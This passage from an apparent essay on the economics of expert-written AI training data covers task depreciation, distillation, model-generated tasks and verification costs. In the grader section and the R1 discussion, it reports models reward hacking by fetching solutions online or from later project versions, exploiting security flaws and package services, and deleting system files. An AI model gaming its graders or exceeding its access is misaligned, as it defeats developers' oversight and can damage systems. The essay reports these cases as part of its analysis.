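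In that case the expert share could fall even with a fixed recipe of, say, 64 attempts per task, depending on how much longer experts need to write the longer tasks. The share would stay the same if writing time grew about 3.2 times. If writing time grew fivefold, like the tasks, the cost of expert work per task would rise 5.2-fold, more than the cost of compute, and the share would rise. The share would fall if writing time only doubled. Foody forecasts much longer tasks but gives no timetable, so we can't tell from his forecast whether writing time will grow that fast.

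Developers' budgets reflect all of these forces at once. OpenAI's spending on data went from about 10% of its research compute in 2024 to a planned 11% of training spending in 2025. If only the price of an operation had changed, the ratio should have risen to about 12.5% at an elasticity of 0.5, and to nearly 16% at an elasticity near 0. These differences are too small to mean much, especially since the 2024 figure included licensed text. A five-year period would be a better test, because an elasticity of 0.5 would raise expert data from 10% of compute spending to about 30%. OpenAI's forecasts for the rest of the decade put the ratio nearer 5%, so the company seems to expect to need far less new expert work per dollar of compute.

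## Expert data can be stored, reused and copied

OpenAI's forecasts make more sense if expert data lasts, because a developer that already owns a large collection of tasks needs to buy fewer new ones. That would weaken the argument's fifth premise, that developers must buy expert work again for each advance. Baumol's quartet has to play again for every audience, but a due-diligence task is more like a recording. A lawyer writes it once, several models can train on it, and everyone who uses those models benefits.

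### A stock that wears out

Economists call something that lasts a stock. Each year's purchases add to it, and depreciation is the share that loses its usefulness. For expert data:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − depreciation) + new data

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on tasks that cost $1,000 each, so it adds 100,000 tasks a year to its stock. The table compares the case where tasks stay useful forever with the case where half the stock becomes useless each year because models have mastered it.

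| End of year | Useful tasks, no depreciation | Useful tasks, half lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 175,000 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 193,750 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 199,805 |

With depreciation, the stock levels off at 200,000 tasks, where each year's losses equal the new purchases. From then on, the developer spends $100 million a year to maintain that stock, and it would have to spend twice as much to maintain twice as many tasks. Without depreciation, it could stop buying after ten years and still have a million tasks.

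Depreciation matters less when spending is growing quickly, because most of the stock is then recent. OpenAI's 2025 forecast showed spending on experts and environments growing about 50% a year. At that rate and constant prices, a stock of tasks that never wears out ends up three times as large as the latest year's purchases, and a stock that loses half its tasks each year ends up 1.5 times as large. Both stocks then grow 50% a year.

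Tasks are dropped at a pass rate of about 70%, so we can roughly estimate how long they stay useful. Mercor's training of GLM 4.7 multiplied the model's odds of success in corporate law by about 7.3. Two improvements of that size would raise a task's pass rate from 2% to about 52%, and a third would raise it to 89%. A task that started at 30% would pass the cutoff during the first improvement. If a developer makes two such improvements a year, the task that started at 2% lasts a little over a year and the one that started at 30% lasts about five months. Two a year is a guess, but if it is right, an estimate that half the stock is lost each year is, if anything, too low.

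However, some tasks become more useful over time. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested buying a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because once the model has improved on the easier tasks, it can start learning from the ones it could not solve at first. A developer can therefore buy some tasks before its model is able to learn from them.

Tasks that models have mastered also remain useful, because developers reuse successful attempts as worked examples when they train later models. A new model can then learn the skill without anyone hiring the lawyers again. One interviewee thought this use would become more important, though it may not be why developers buy tasks today. The fifth premise therefore seems right about new skills, which need new tasks, but wrong about skills a developer's models already have.

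### One bill, many users

Because a trained skill lasts and any number of people can use it, even very inefficient training can pay. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, notes that a student might practice a textbook problem once or twice, while a model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, since that person could then work on only one project at a time. For a model, the comparison is different:

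cost per session = cost of training ÷ number of sessions + cost of running the model

Suppose 300 experts each spend 200 hours on one skill at $90 an hour. Their pay comes to $5.4 million, and compute, checking and vendors' margins might bring the total to $10 million. If people use the skill in a billion sessions, training adds one cent to the cost of each. Even if training were ten times less efficient, it would add only ten cents, a tiny amount compared with a lawyer's fee.

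Training a model looks much harder to justify for rare skills. If only 2,000 specialists need the skill, the training costs $5,000 per specialist, and the developer may never do it. Patel also accepts that some jobs involve unfamiliar problems every day, which no one can train for in advance.

If the number of users grows tenfold, a developer can spend ten times as much on experts at the same cost per user. That is a good answer to the worry that expert data will become unaffordable, but a weaker one to the worry that each dollar will buy less progress, because having more users doesn't make the next advance any cheaper.

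### Whether one occupation's tasks help with another

The total cost also depends on how many skills need their own experts. If training on office work makes a model better at programming, a developer can buy fewer programming tasks.

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, with no programming tasks. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on 40 unseen office tasks, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software repairs.

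The model also ran formal tests in 73% of its programming attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. Ritchie and colleagues think it learned to keep track of its goals and check its work, which helps in any long task.

The experiment was a single training run, and some of the gain may have come from imitating Kimi. Nobody trained a second copy on an equal budget of programming tasks, so the results don't show how much money the transfer would save. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert data.

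Another Surge AI experiment found similar gains, apparently without examples from another model. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. The model's pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on unseen tasks of the same kind, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks include managing server clusters and grading students' assignments.

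Researchers at Meta found the opposite. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller Llama model in one of four simple settings (online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle, household chores and a science laboratory) and tested it in the others. Success in the other settings fell in 16 of the 18 reported comparisons. For instance, training on shopping raised the model's success at shopping by 23.6 percentage points but cut its success at household chores from 25.8% to 10.8%.

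Some of that damage is preventable. Training on the puzzle cut the model's shopping success from 34.4% to 15.0%, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% if the model had first imitated examples that included shopping. The abstract puzzle did less harm to other skills than the more realistic household chores did, perhaps because it gave the model more information to process and required longer plans. Adding irrelevant details to the training settings also helped in most cases.

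Transfer seems to depend heavily on what the model already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on 3,000 examples from each of six fields, separately and together. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, improved even when the training examples came from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables improved mainly when the examples came from the same field. Within mathematics and programming, training on other fields raised scores much less on harder tests than on easier ones.

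That is a bad sign for frontier developers, who buy tasks because they are hard and unfamiliar. However, a model trained on all six fields together did about as well in each field as one trained on that field alone, and sometimes better, so mixing fields doesn't have to cause the losses that Liu and colleagues found. But the order of training can matter a lot. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than one that stopped after science.

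Results are just as mixed when agents write down lessons for later use and the model stays unchanged. In *GDPevo* (2026), lessons from five tasks in business-management software improved results in finance by 6.5 points, almost as much as in the original field. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), instructions for handling PDF files that had been improved in one job role lowered scores in another by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

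The most likely explanation is that general habits transfer well but professional knowledge doesn't. A model that learns to check its work while scheduling meetings can also check a legal memo, but it still won't be able to identify which missing lease is a serious problem for the buyer.

Suppose each occupation needs $10 million of tasks, and $6 million of that teaches habits that every occupation shares. Teaching 100 occupations separately would cost $1 billion. If the model has to learn the shared habits only once, the cost falls to $6 million plus 100 times $4 million, or $406 million. Each additional occupation then adds $4 million instead of $10 million. None of these experiments measured how much is shared, and the best models may already have most of the shared habits, in which case developers have already received much of the saving.

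### Why followers stay close

A company can avoid paying for much of the expert work by training its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes American companies as distilling from human experts and Chinese companies as distilling from American models, because this costs far less and works nearly as well.

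Copying can be cheap. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fudan University. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange. The exchanges would then total about 160 billion tokens and cost about $2.4 million at $15 per million tokens. The same money would buy only 2,400 expert tasks at $1,000 each.

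Patel infers from how quickly rivals catch up that data must be the main driver of progress. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that rivals can copy data by querying a model, but can't copy its training tricks or design details that way. If those were the main source of progress, catching up would take longer.

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three in their earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. If the open model must score strictly higher, the 2026 gap is six months.

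Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Some of open models' progress may therefore be specific to the public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private, so the true gap is probably longer.

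Even a short lag doesn't show that followers are copying data, because methods spread quickly too. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors had their own within months. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, before its full design was public. Researchers also change jobs and talk to one another. The claim that rivals can't easily copy training tricks is therefore the weakest step in Patel's inference.

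*Keeping up with the GPTs* offers another explanation, suggesting that followers have stayed a fairly constant distance behind because the gap in compute hasn't changed much. It estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, which narrows a tenfold disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Smaller copies also perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%.

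Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks distillation is becoming less important. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says developers mostly use it early in post-training to introduce a new kind of reasoning, and then need a great deal of reinforcement learning. He also says the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

The Zyphra essay agrees, and argues that the harder problems in reinforcement learning include getting varied environments and graders that models can't cheat. A rival can collect Claude's answers by asking it questions, but not the tasks and rubrics that made it good at answering.

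This makes Patel's view of data more plausible in one respect, but it weakens his argument from the short lag. If the stock of tasks matters most, distillation gives followers a useful start, but they still have to build or buy their own tasks to keep improving. Copying alone would not explain the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, which *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites as a case where a model accused of copying is no longer simply a weaker version of the original.

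### Who pays the experts if rivals can copy

Copying reduces what a developer can earn from expert data. Suppose the data for a new skill costs $10 million, and the skill brings in $2 million a month after running costs until a rival offers it too. With a four-month lead, the developer earns $8 million and loses $2 million overall, while with a seven-month lead it earns $14 million and makes a $4 million profit. Its income wouldn't really drop to zero when the rival arrived, but a few months' difference in the lead can still determine whether it recovers the cost of the data.

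*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models competition between a company that pays for data and one that copies its model. The copier can charge less because it avoids the cost of acquiring the data. A large enough penalty deters copying completely if the company can reliably detect it. But copying can benefit users by raising the quality of the models they can choose from.

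Distillation also makes exclusive data less valuable. A developer might pay extra to be a task's only buyer, then sell access to the trained model, whose answers competitors could use to copy much of what it learned from the task. Developers can hide the model's reasoning. Lambert considers that reasoning essential for good training examples, though he says copiers have found ways to extract it. Developers can also offer their best models only to selected customers, but then fewer users would share the cost of the experts.

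The technology analyst Ben Thompson has proposed a US law that would make copying easier by stopping companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, according to Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. He thinks that distillation is nearly impossible to prevent anyway and that the law would help American open models.

If copying stays easy, a skill can lose most of its commercial value within months, even though the model retains it. A developer that wants to stay ahead then has to keep paying experts for new skills, much as the fifth premise predicts, while the developers behind it get many of the older skills for very little money.

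## When models write their own training data

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, but it can use its own model for some of the work it would otherwise pay experts to do. It then pays only for the compute to generate the text, so each job that models take over shifts spending from wages to compute, which keeps getting cheaper. If models could do all of these jobs, the argument's fourth premise, that compute cannot fully replace expert work, would be false.

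Experts supply tasks, answers for a model to imitate, judgments about which of two answers is better, and graders, all of which a model might supply instead. According to *Self-Instruct* (2022), people find it hard to write tasks and answers in bulk because inventing new tasks takes creativity and solving them takes expertise. In its method, a language model writes the tasks and answers itself, then trains on those that pass a filter.

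### Answers and judgments

The best-known experiment with model-written answers is R1-Zero, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a model that had learned only from general text and gave it questions with known answers, but no worked solutions. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and a program checked its final answers. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

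This took about 100,000 chip-hours, according to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an essay on the machine learning site Hugging Face. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $200,000, or four cents an attempt. DeepSeek's training questions included 26,000 in mathematics. Paying experts $90 an hour to spend half an hour writing a solution to each of those would have cost $1.17 million.

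People had still written many of the questions and answers, for exams and competitions. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a model rewrote much more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek later collected about 600,000 more worked examples by keeping a model's correct attempts.

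Writing and conversation have no known answers to check against, so DeepSeek used a model to judge answers when training R1. Constitutional AI, which Barber and Denain mention as a forerunner of today's training environments, had already used a model to judge answers against principles that people wrote. For R1, an earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of answers to a request four times, in random order because models can favor whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and used them to train a model that scores answers.

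People would have needed 2,200 hours to judge the pairs at two minutes each. At a generalist's rate of $20 an hour, that would have cost $44,000, so the saving was small. DeepSeek used the scoring model for only the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because longer training with it led to reward hacking.

### Tasks and graders

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without human-written questions as well. Their model first writes a short program and an input, and the programming language Python runs the program to get the output. The model then sees only part of this and has to work out the rest, which may be the output, an input or the program itself. If a share p of its attempts at a task succeed, the model's reward for having written that task is

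1 − p if p is between 0 and 1

0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

The model therefore earns most for tasks that it can only just solve, and nothing for tasks that would give it no training signal.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its own input. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score in programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model of the same size, trained on 57,000 human-curated examples, scored 48.6.

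Human data still had advantages. The self-taught model scored 39.1 in mathematics, while a model that started from the same point and trained on 484,000 curated examples scored 45.8, though the second model became much worse at programming. When training started from a Llama model, curated data raised the average score by 4.5 points and self-written tasks raised it by 3.2.

Python did all the grading in that experiment. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model writes the grader too. It starts from a category of task, such as planning a trip, and fills a database with information from the internet. It then writes a simple task, a program that solves it, and another that checks solutions. Once the solution passes the check, the model makes the task harder and updates both programs. One resulting task is to plan a three-day itinerary with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and with spending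 limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such an itinerary takes a lot of searching, but a short program can check one.

DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 each, these tasks would have cost between $0.9 million and $8.8 million. They were also hard enough to be useful. On a sample of 50, the model that wrote them succeeded 12% of the time on its first try, and the best closed model succeeded 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved results on three separate tool-use benchmarks, while training only on search and programming did not.

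Engineers still had to design the system, but no expert wrote or graded a task. This worked because DeepSeek chose tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. A due-diligence memo is harder to check, because nobody can write a short program that decides whether it shows good judgment.

### The state of the method in late 2026

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the most ambitious use of model-written tasks so far. DeepSeek trained its model to write better tasks, rewarding it when they were difficult and free of serious flaws. For programming, several agents divide the work:

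1. One agent checks that a software project can run and be tested automatically, chooses a starting point, and decides what the solver should build.
2. A second agent sets up the project, writes the tests, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector looks for errors, for mismatches between the tests and the instructions, and for ways to cheat.
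5. A repair agent fixes any problems and sends the task back for another check.

DeepSeek kept its training methods the same and attributes "essentially all" of the improvement from post-training to the scale, variety and checkability of this data. The finished model roughly matches closed frontier models on several standard tests of programming and office work.

Most of the remaining human input is a by-product of other work. DeepSeek's employees and partners use the model in their normal jobs, and can choose to send back records of what they did and where the model failed. The system turns these records into new tasks, and also uses public code from GitHub. A programmer who reports a failure contributes expertise, but DeepSeek doesn't have to pay for ten hours of task writing to get it.

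The claim about "essentially all" of the gains compares better data with better training algorithms, not model-written tasks with expert-written ones. DeepSeek also increased the number of rollouts, so some of the gains came from compute. The model still trails much larger ones on science tasks that need expert-level knowledge. That may be because nobody paid scientists to write tasks, or just because a smaller model stores fewer facts.

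Other developers are doing similar work. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), agents turn the functions of existing software into programming tasks and write tasks with rubrics for other kinds of work. *QUEST* (2026) trains models to search for facts and write reports with citations, using only synthetic tasks graded with trees of criteria. Its largest model had the best overall results among recent open agents on eight benchmarks, so the approach can work outside mathematics and programming.

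*Micius-Flash* (2026) uses experts at the start of the process to review realistic work scenarios from the semiconductor industry, which models then expand into environments and tasks. If reviewing a scenario takes ten hours at $100 an hour, and models turn it into 50 usable tasks, the expert cost per task is $20.

### What a checked task costs

Someone may still have to check what the models produce. Suppose a model generates candidate tasks for $5 each, automatic filters keep one in ten, and an expert earning $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each survivor. If the expert accepts them all, the cost of an accepted task is

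cost per candidate ÷ share that survives + hourly pay × hours of checking

which comes to $50 for generation and $25 for the expert, or $75 in total. A third of that is human labor.

If generation becomes ten times cheaper, the same task costs $5 + $25 = $30, and 83% of that goes to human checking. Another tenfold drop would save only $4.50. This is the Baumol effect again, at the checking step. Better filters have the same limit, because they reduce only the generation cost. The task is still far cheaper than one that costs $200 or more, but it can't cost less than $25 unless experts check faster or check fewer tasks.

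Some tasks are already close to that point. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), four methods of generating environments each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 that passed automatic verification. At $15 per million tokens, that is 34 to 43 cents per environment. If an expert checked each one for 15 minutes, the expert's pay would make up about 98% of the cost.

How much the developer gains from cheaper generation depends mostly on how long checking takes:

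| Expert time to check a task | Cost per task | Human share | Cost if generation is ten times cheaper | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 0% | $5 | 0% |
| 15 minutes | $75 | 33% | $30 | 83% |
| 3 hours | $350 | 86% | $305 | 98% |
| 20 hours | $2,050 | 98% | $2,005 | over 99% |

Mathematics is now close to the first row. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to check, but a computer can verify each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean at almost no cost. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) counts the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the open problems that AI agents have solved. OpenAI released a formal proof along with the announcement. Someone has to confirm that a formal statement matches the original question, but only once, however many attempts the model makes.

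Programming needs almost no human graders when the tests are good. Foody says in the Sequoia Capital talk that cybersecurity may not always need human graders either, because one model can attack a system while another defends it. Experts are still useful for designing realistic systems to attack.

Legal judgment belongs in the lower rows. Whether a missing lease should stop an acquisition depends on what the buyer wants, the price, and what the seller is willing to promise, and no program can settle it. In medicine, patient outcomes settle some questions, but they can take years to appear, and a doctor can't compare two treatments by giving both to the same patient.

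*AutoGym* (2026) describes two usual ways to grade a task when its solution wasn't specified in advance. People can determine the right outcome, which is expensive, or a model can judge it, but model judges favor longer answers and answers in certain positions, and they score inconsistently. *AutoGym* avoids both options by fixing the solution before generating the task. A developer could do something similar in law by planting a clause in a data room and asking the model to find it. It would then be easy to grade whether the model found the clause, but not whether it correctly judged how much the clause matters.

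A developer doesn't have to check every task, though. Checking pays when

share of faulty tasks × cost of a faulty task > cost of a check

Erdil and colleagues estimate that training on a task uses $2,400 of compute. If a faulty task wastes all of it, spending $25 to check each task is worthwhile when more than about 1% of tasks are faulty. If the compute costs only $240, the threshold rises to about 10%. Cheaper compute can therefore replace some expert checking, because each faulty task wastes less money. The calculation leaves out the damage from training a model to do the wrong thing, which may matter more than the wasted compute.

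### When the expert is wrong

Checking also assumes that the expert knows better than the model, and an experiment by Chandra and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems that had definite answers and would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of $2.33.

Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first because the physicists who wrote the problems had made subtle errors in their own solutions. Chandra and colleagues found these errors when they consulted the physicists, and in every case the corrected solution matched Astra's.

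A physicist who earns $170 an hour costs $1,360 for eight hours of work, almost 600 times as much as the model's answer. Checking a solution may not be much cheaper than producing one. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) points out that experts often have to work through a long solution in detail to find a mistake.

Still, the physicists could recognize their errors once they had a reason to look. A developer could therefore save expert time by having people check only the tasks where a model disagrees with the reference solution or with another model. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), Google's Gemini reviewed the problems and official solutions from an international physics competition and found a few errors. People confirmed the errors and found no earlier public mention of them. But this method misses mistakes that the models and the experts share.

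Experts are also still needed to identify the source of errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists audited answers in their own subfields and attributed each error to the model, the grader, or the benchmark itself. The scores meant little until the physicists repaired or removed the faulty questions.

At some point, experts might be unable to judge a model's work even after careful review. The effect of their mistakes then depends on the type of grader. If an expert's reference solution gives the wrong number, the model will almost never produce the same wrong number. The pass rate stays near zero, so the developer wastes compute but the model learns nothing false. A mistaken criterion in a rubric is more dangerous, because a model can easily satisfy it. If a lawyer wrongly requires every memo to call a certain clause harmless, the model will learn to say so.

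Fields that depend on rubrics would have the most trouble with models that outperform their experts. Mathematics and programming would have less trouble, because proof checkers and tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. In the experimental sciences, a developer could test a model's claims in a laboratory, so it would be limited mainly by equipment and the time experiments take rather than by expert judgment.

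Experts may still be needed to choose the questions. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are poor at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard, and that the new problems agents propose have details people find uninteresting. They base this on experience and conversations, and say they can't quantify it.

### Losing rare cases

An older objection to synthetic data is that quality declines when models learn from the output of other models. Researchers call this model collapse, and probability explains much of it. Suppose one in 1,000 human-written legal documents contains an unusual but important clause, and a model learns to reproduce that frequency exactly. If a developer generates 1,000 documents to train the next model, the chance that none of them contains the clause is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn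 about the clause, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

The simplest remedy is to keep human-written documents in every training set. If the originals are always there, a bad sample in one generation can't remove the clause permanently. This costs little because the developer can reuse the same documents each time.

Mixtures of human and synthetic text have worked well at large scale. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* describes how Arcee AI trained a 400-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. About 47% of the tokens were synthetic, mostly rewritten from real web pages. The model matched similar ones on standard benchmarks. Generating the synthetic text took more than a million chip-hours, or at least $2 million at $2 an hour. In another project, BeyondWeb, rewriting pages in many styles kept improving results over longer training, while using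 a single style soon stopped helping.

These projects used general text, not expert tasks, and standard benchmarks are a poor way to detect the loss of rare knowledge. The essay's author also wants developers to use far more compute on data. But the results show that model-written text that stays close to human sources doesn't ruin a model trained on it.

Grading the output also helps. When DeepSeek kept only R1's correct solutions, each check added information that wasn't in the model's output. Training on model output is most dangerous where nobody can grade it reliably, which is mainly in the fields where checking is expensive.

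### Graders that models can fool

Reward hacking is a more immediate problem. DeepSeek avoided learned graders when training R1 on mathematics and programming because models can exploit them in long training runs. But models can also exploit programs that check answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe models looking up a solution online, or finding it in a later version of the project they were supposed to repair. The interviewees still considered reward hacking a top concern, even though models' behavior had improved over the previous year.

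While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek saw agents exploit recently published security flaws and obtain answers from the service that supplies software packages. Agents also deleted essential system files, sometimes by accident. In response, DeepSeek restricted what each agent could access and counted a crashed environment as a failed attempt.

Even rare cheating does a lot of harm when a task is difficult. If a model honestly solves a task 2% of the time and cheats successfully 1% of the time, a third of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. If the honest rate is 0.2% and the cheating rate is still 1%, the share rises to 83%. Graders therefore have to become more reliable as tasks get harder, or the model mostly learns to cheat.

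Models can do some of this work. DeepSeek's inspector agents look for ways to cheat before a task enters training, and DeepSeek checks tasks again whenever it reuses them. These checks use compute, and the restrictions take security engineers' time, so the developer relies on its own staff rather than on lawyers and doctors. But in law, an inspector has to decide whether a memo is good or only appears to meet the rubric, which takes much of the judgment the developer was trying to avoid paying for.

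### Tasks that no attempt solves

A model can't learn from its own successes on tasks it never solves. For V3.2, DeepSeek kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which removed broken tasks but also very hard ones. A task that the model solves 2% of the time has an 87% chance of being kept, but one that it solves 0.1% of the time has only a 10% chance. Synthetic data therefore tends to cover skills that the model already has to some extent.

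The boundary moves as a model improves. In *Absolute Zero*, the average improvement was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion, so putting compute into a bigger model can make self-training more productive. Hints also help, as in Beliaev's experiment with partial solutions, but someone or something has to supply the solution first.

Hard tasks can also be difficult to generate. *AutoGym* reports that tasks a model writes in one pass are often easy for similar models, even when the wording is complicated. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by how often the model succeeds rather than by how hard a task looks.

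None of these methods can supply facts that a model has never seen. If an experienced lawyer knows that a regulator objects to a certain kind of merger, and nobody has written it down, a model can't discover it by practicing. The developer has to pay someone who knows it. But that person might need only a few minutes to explain it, and models could then write hundreds of tasks that use it.

### Experts with AI help

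Experts and models increasingly build tasks together. Foody describes lawyers who write a scenario and outline the data room, while models fill in most of the documents. Experts can also build the grader with an AI assistant that answers questions about a model's attempt and shows where it went wrong. He says this makes experts much more efficient, though he still thinks most tasks need a person.

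The savings from this kind of help are also limited, because experts still have to check the work. Take the earlier example of a task that needs ten hours to write and three to check, at $100 an hour. If AI reduces the writing to two hours, the labor cost falls from $1,300 to $500. If it eliminates the writing, the three hours of checking still cost $300. The labor cost therefore can't fall by more than a factor of 4.3 unless checking gets faster as well.

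An expert who starts from a model's draft may also accept the model's errors. A tired contractor might approve a plausible rubric without thinking about what it leaves out. The developer then gets little more than it would from a contractor who pastes in a model's answer.

Vendors' sales suggest that developers still want a lot of expert work. The host of the Sequoia Capital talk said Mercor's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months, and Foody says some frontier developers buy 50,000 tasks a month. These developers have the best models and could generate tasks for only the cost of compute, so they would be unlikely to pay Mercor's prices if their own models could do the job equally well.

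Growing sales of expert-written tasks don't show that experts are as necessary as before. Suppose AI help lets an expert write twice as many tasks in an hour, and the price of a task falls by half. If developers respond by buying four times as many tasks, spending and expert hours both double, even though each task takes half as much expert time.

The number of expert hours per task would be much better evidence, but vendors don't publish it. Foody's figures give only a rough maximum. A customer that buys 50,000 tasks a month gets 150,000 in a quarter, and Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. If Mercor had one such customer, the average was at most about 17 hours per task, and if it had three, at most about six. The third premise depends on how quickly hours per task are changing. If they fell by a third every year while hourly pay stayed the same, the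 labor cost of a task would fall as fast as the price of an operation.

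## What this implies for growth rates, frontier costs and timelines

A developer can make up for costlier training by spending more, so the effect of expert costs on progress depends on budgets as well as prices. In log points a year,

growth in training = growth in budget + compute share × rate at which compute gets cheaper − expert share × growth in expert pay

"Training" here means the combined input of compute and expert work, and each input's share is its fraction of spending. The formula comes from dividing the budget by the cost of a unit of training.

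### Ten years with and without growing budgets

In the earlier ten-year example, experts start at 10% of the cost, compute halves in price every two years and expert pay rises 3% a year. If the budget grows 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of frontier training runs has since 2016, it contributes 0.875 log points a year to the growth of training, and cheaper training contributes another 0.309. Training therefore grows by 1.18 log points, or 3.3-fold, a year at first. After ten years at an elasticity of 0.5, experts account for 42% of spending and growth has slowed to 1.06 log points, or 2.9-fold, a year.

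If the budget stays flat, growth comes only from cheaper training and slows from 0.31 log points a year to 0.19, or from 36% a year to 21%. That loss of 0.12 log points is almost two-fifths of the growth, whereas the same loss is a tenth of the growth when budgets are rising quickly.

The difference is easier to see as a delay. Suppose a forecaster extends the first year's growth rate for ten years. The table shows how late the developer reaches the amount of training the forecaster expected.

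| Elasticity | Budget grows 2.4-fold a year | Flat budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | On time |
| 0.5 | 6 months late | 3 years late |
| Near 0 | 17 months late | Never |

The last entry is "never" because the forecaster expects a unit of training to become 22 times cheaper, but at an elasticity near 0 it never becomes more than about six times cheaper.

No budget can grow 2.4-fold a year for ten years, though. A developer that spends $10 billion today would end up spending 6,300 times as much, or $63 trillion, which is around half of the world's annual economic output. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would take 20 years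 to spend that much at the third-quarter rate, but less than two and a half years if its spending keeps quadrupling every year.

So fast growth might continue for a few more years before the right-hand column starts to matter. By then, experts' share of the cost may also have risen. The Baumol effect poses little risk to forecasts for 2028, but it could throw forecasts for the mid-2030s off by years.

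Higher pay is a very small part of this. At a 10% share, a 3% raise takes away only 0.003 log points a year. Longer tasks could have a much larger effect. Suppose the time experts need for each task doubles every year, and the longer tasks teach the model no more than the short ones did. That adds 0.69 log points a year to pay growth in the last term of the formula. Once experts make up 42% of the cost, a developer with a flat budget could afford about 10% less training every year. Longer tasks are still a bigger concern than wages, though this estimate is too pessimistic because long tasks presumably do teach more and AI help reduces the hours.

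### What a trend line assumes

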